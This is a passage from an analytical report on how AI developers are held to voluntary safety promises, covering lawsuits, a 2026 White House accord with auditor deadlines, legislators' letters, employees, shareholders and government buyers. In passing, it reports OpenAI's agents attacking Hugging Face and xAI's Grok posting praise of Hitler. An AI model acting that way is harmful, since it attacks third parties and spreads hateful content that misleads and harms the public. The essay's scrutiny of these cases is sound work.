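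Later cases involved companies that used AI in their main products. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, because most orders still needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

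All four cases involved companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. A claim about safety can mislead investors in the same way, but it is usually harder to disprove. Investigators could count the orders that Presto's staff had handled, but they would find it much harder to show that a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk was too low, unless the developer's own documents contained a higher one.

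### ExxonMobil's two carbon costs

A document like that was the basis of New York's case against ExxonMobil, the closest precedent for a lawsuit over what an AI company tells different audiences. In 2018 the state's attorney general accused the company of using two sets of figures for the future cost of carbon emissions. ExxonMobil had told investors that it assumed a "proxy cost" rising to as much as $80 a tonne by 2040 in developed countries. The state said that ExxonMobil's planners had used lower costs, or none, when they evaluated many projects, and that this made the company's assets look safer from climate policy than they were.

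ExxonMobil answered that the figures measured different things. It used the proxy cost to estimate how climate policies around the world would affect demand for oil and gas. The lower figures were estimates of the taxes and fees that a particular project would have to pay under local law. A company could reasonably expect strict policies worldwide and still expect a project in Alberta to pay only what Alberta charged.

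New York sued ExxonMobil under the Martin Act, an unusually powerful state law that doesn't require proof that the defendant intended to deceive or that any investor relied on what it said. Even so, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled against the state in December 2019, after a 12-day trial, because it had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He noted that no investor had testified to being misled, and wrote that he was deciding a securities case, not whether ExxonMobil was responsible for climate change.

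New York had found different numbers for what looked like the same cost, but the company showed that both could be true because they differed in scope. AI companies could often make the same argument. Anthropic and California define "catastrophic risk" differently, so Anthropic could tell investors that a risk was low under its own definition and tell the state that it was significant under SB 53 without contradicting itself. A prosecutor would have to show that investors reasonably understood the two statements to refer to the same risk, and that the difference mattered to them.

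Such cases could still succeed after this ruling. ExxonMobil's cost figures were assumptions about policy decades ahead, and the judge doubted that they affected what investors would pay for the shares. A developer that told investors it had withheld a model over a failed test, when it had already released it, would be misstating a present fact about its main product.

### Promises to donors

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, so it also made promises to its donors. Elon Musk, one of its founders, contributed $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission by building a profit-making company. The claims that went to the jury were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using donated assets for something other than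 the charitable purpose they were given for.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

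The result shows why drift can be hard to challenge in court. Musk had three years to sue, but he sued five years after OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019. When a company moves away from a promise in small steps, each step may seem too minor to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline may pass before the change is obvious.

Besides donors, California's attorney general can enforce a charity's promises, because he supervises charitable assets. His office investigated OpenAI's restructuring for a year and a half before the company completed it in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. He obtained those terms without a trial, seven months before the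 jury rejected Musk's case.

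## What holds a company to a promise that no law enforces?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces no fine or court order. Unless it wants to keep the promise anyway, it will do so only if somebody is likely to notice a breach and can make the company regret it. Legislators, journalists, employees, shareholders and government buyers have all put this kind of pressure on AI companies, with mixed results.

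### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 relies entirely on such pressure. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its core is a set of four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. Each company promises to have:

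1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
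4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Banks divide up the checking of their own risks in a similar way, but a banking supervisor can inspect and fine them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no penalty and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

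Trump gave two reasons to expect the companies to comply anyway. He said that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake", and that they will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The first reason is partly right, since a serious accident could ruin a company. But the company wouldn't suffer all the harm, so its own interest justifies less caution than the public might want. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar point in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and called for legal liability and regulation instead.

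The second reason is weaker. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another's controls. Even if Alder, the fictional developer, heard from a new recruit that a rival had no working audit, it might keep quiet to avoid questions about its own audit.

Public opinion may do more to hold companies to their promises. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended nine days before the signing, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But voters and customers can react only to failures they hear about.

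The government has a task force to follow up the accord. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to do its work, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

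On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team that checks the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing its technical controls |
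| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members review whether it is complying |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a company that hasn't hired one will have broken a promise. The last item is less binding than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting could still say it had complied.

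The deadlines are in an odd order. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to check. The board committees may also meet before any audit is finished because, as Stan points out, the audits have no deadline.

The published commitments don't require the companies to show the results to the public, or even to the government. They also let each company choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. An auditor could truthfully confirm that Alder's controls were "operating as intended" even if Alder had set very low standards for them.

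### Letters from legislators

Legislators can ask a company to explain itself even when they have no law to enforce. In 2025 British parliamentarians tried this with Google.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. After journalists noticed, a Google product director told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow once the model was generally available. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users. It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

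In August, 60 members of the British Parliament accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to set a timetable for publishing its safety reports and to stop treating a publicly available model as not yet deployed. Google told Time it was fulfilling its commitments. It named some of its outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, but said the institute had received the model only after its release.

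So the letter produced a missing fact, but Google made no new promise and offered no timetable. It had a reasonable defence on timing, because the Seoul text requires companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks but sets no deadline for doing so. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on every significant new model. That promise was closer to the parliamentarians' complaint, but it had no deadline either.

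Google's practice did improve. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published safety documents with the model and said it had given the British institute early access. The letter may have helped, but Google had also signed the EU Code by then, and California's SB 53 was about to make some safety reporting compulsory.

American senators had less success with OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far for research on how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a team for this work but disbanded it the following May, after the team's leaders resigned. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

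Five senators wrote to Sam Altman in July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI would honour the promise. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the whole company, not the work of one team. That answer changed the promise and made it far easier to keep, because "safety work" can include filtering out everyday harmful content, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would show whether it kept either version.

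### Employees and the press

The senators and Fortune both relied on people who knew what had happened inside OpenAI, and the company had made it risky for such people to talk. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over the company's approach to safety, had refused to sign.

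Altman apologised the day after the article appeared. He said that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Within a week the company was telling former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. This is the clearest case here of exposure changing what a company did. It was also an easy change to make, since OpenAI was giving up a threat it said it had never used, and keeping the threat could have driven away staff it needed.

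The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about a gap in whistleblower law. Ordinary protections mainly cover people who report illegal activity, but breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has closed part of this gap in California. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report their employer. They must reasonably believe that the employer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally.

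Suppose Alder never hires the auditor it promised the White House. SB 53 would protect a safety engineer who reported this only if the missing audit created a danger of that kind, or if Alder's published framework also required the audit. It would not protect an accountant who noticed that Alder had never paid an auditor, although accountants are probably more likely than engineers to notice.

Employees can also give a warning that nobody acts on. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, according to emails the newspaper had seen, Duball recounts. The public learned of these warnings two months after the attack. NPR reported that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before the article appeared, so the pause shouldn't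 be counted as a response to it without further evidence.

Employees have sometimes pushed a company into making a new promise. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed those exclusions in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing them, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

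### Shareholders

Investors in a listed company can propose a resolution for other shareholders to vote on. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft for a yearly report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Microsoft's board opposed the resolution, saying its existing and planned reports would cover the subject. About 21% of votes were in favour. Five months later Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI.

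Microsoft had already promised the report in July 2023, when it made the White House commitments, so the report can't have originated with the vote. The vote may have encouraged the company to keep its word.

A proposal at Apple did better, winning about 37% of votes in February 2024. The AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, had requested a report on Apple's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

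Most such shareholder resolutions are only advisory even when they pass. At Meta and Alphabet, they have almost no chance of passing against the founders' wishes, because the founders control more than half the votes. A large minority vote can still embarrass a board, but shareholders have mostly used these resolutions to request new reports rather than to ask why a company broke an old promise.

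Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so shareholders with a large enough stake can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million can be enough. But directors have wide discretion in how they do this. A shareholder who proved that Alder had broken a promise to the British government would still have to show that its directors had neglected their duty.

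### Government buyers

A government can make a company's promise enforceable by writing it into a purchase contract. If Alder's contract with a government agency required an outside audit of its models every year, the agency could cancel the contract when Alder missed an audit.

The American government already sets conditions on the AI it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. The order offers an early test of whether the government will enforce such conditions, though it doesn't make companies keep their voluntary safety commitments.

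That same month, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, which X users spotted within hours. xAI deleted posts, apologised and changed its practice by removing the instructions it blamed for the behaviour. A few days later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. In August a coalition of advocacy groups led by Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it failed the president's test of neutrality and accuracy. In September the government agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents per agency.

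xAI could argue that it had fixed the fault by then. But the government showed little interest in using its purchasing power against the company, which suggests that a condition in a contract is only as strong as the buyer's wish to enforce it. A buyer may even use that power to loosen a company's limits, as the Pentagon tried to do in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Does scrutiny teach companies to promise less?

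Critics who expose broken promises may lead companies to make fewer or vaguer ones, because a company that has promised nothing can't be caught breaking its word. Whether this happens depends on how much a company gives up by keeping its promises and how much it loses by staying silent.

Suppose a safety promise brings Alder goodwill worth 6, and being caught breaking it costs 40. Without extra care, Alder has a 20% chance of breaking the promise. It can spend 4 on extra care to cut that chance to 5%. The table shows what Alder can expect to gain from each choice.

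| Chance that outsiders notice a breach | Promise without extra care | Promise with extra care | No promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 − 6.4 = −0.4 | 6 − 4 − 1.6 = 0.4 | 0 |

Alder does best by making the promise and being careless about it when outsiders notice only half of all breaches, but by taking care to keep it when they notice 80%. Closer scrutiny therefore improves its conduct. But if the extra care cost 5 instead of 4, the careful promise would leave Alder 0.6 worse off under close scrutiny, and it would choose to promise nothing. Scrutiny should therefore do the most good for promises that cost little to keep, such as publishing a report on time. It is more likely to deter companies from making costly ones, such as a promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

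There is some evidence of this from climate policy. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies that had set targets for reducing their emissions, and about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of criticism is one plausible reason. These companies had kept their targets, which is less worrying than abandoning them, but outsiders can't hold a company to a target they don't know about.

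The evidence from AI companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and began to label some safety goals as "not hard commitments", and Google loosened its wording about putting a model on hold. Both changes fit the theory that companies retreat from promises that critics might catch them breaking, but they also fit the companies' stated reasons, which were mainly about competitors. Anthropic is among the most closely watched developers and still has one of the longest lists of commitments, while DeepSeek has promised much less and attracts far less criticism for breaking its word. Scrutiny may not discourage promises much, or it may just be that making promises attracts scrutiny.

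The accord, by contrast, became more specific. It had no dates in September, when critics complained to NPR about its vague language, but it had five dates in December. Public attention may have made these promises firmer, though the task force's own timetable probably mattered too.

The best argument for encouraging voluntary promises is that they can become law. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature noted that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported enough. It then required large developers to publish a framework. Legislators could more easily require something that several companies were already doing, and companies could hardly argue that it was impossible.

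The federal government turned part of a voluntary promise into a duty, then removed the duty. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the order as building on the voluntary commitments of 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months.

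The signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. That could still happen, but Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. If Congress copied the accord, it might also copy its gaps. Companies that expect their promises to become law have a reason to keep them modest, and the six signatories could cite the accord as proof that the industry had agreed on what was reasonable.

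The two arguments are compatible, because a promise is most likely to become law if it is easy for companies to keep. California made companies publish a framework, as many already did, but it didn't require them to stop work on a model whose risks they couldn't control. They had promised to do that at Seoul, and some had since moved away from the promise. Requiring publication also removes part of the reward for silence, since a large developer can no longer avoid criticism in California by having no framework, though it can still write a vague one.

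Critics can reduce the reward for silence by also asking companies about promises they declined to make. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so neither has to hire an auditor by 31 December. If journalists ask only the six signatories for their auditors' names in January, Microsoft and Amazon will face less scrutiny than the companies that signed.
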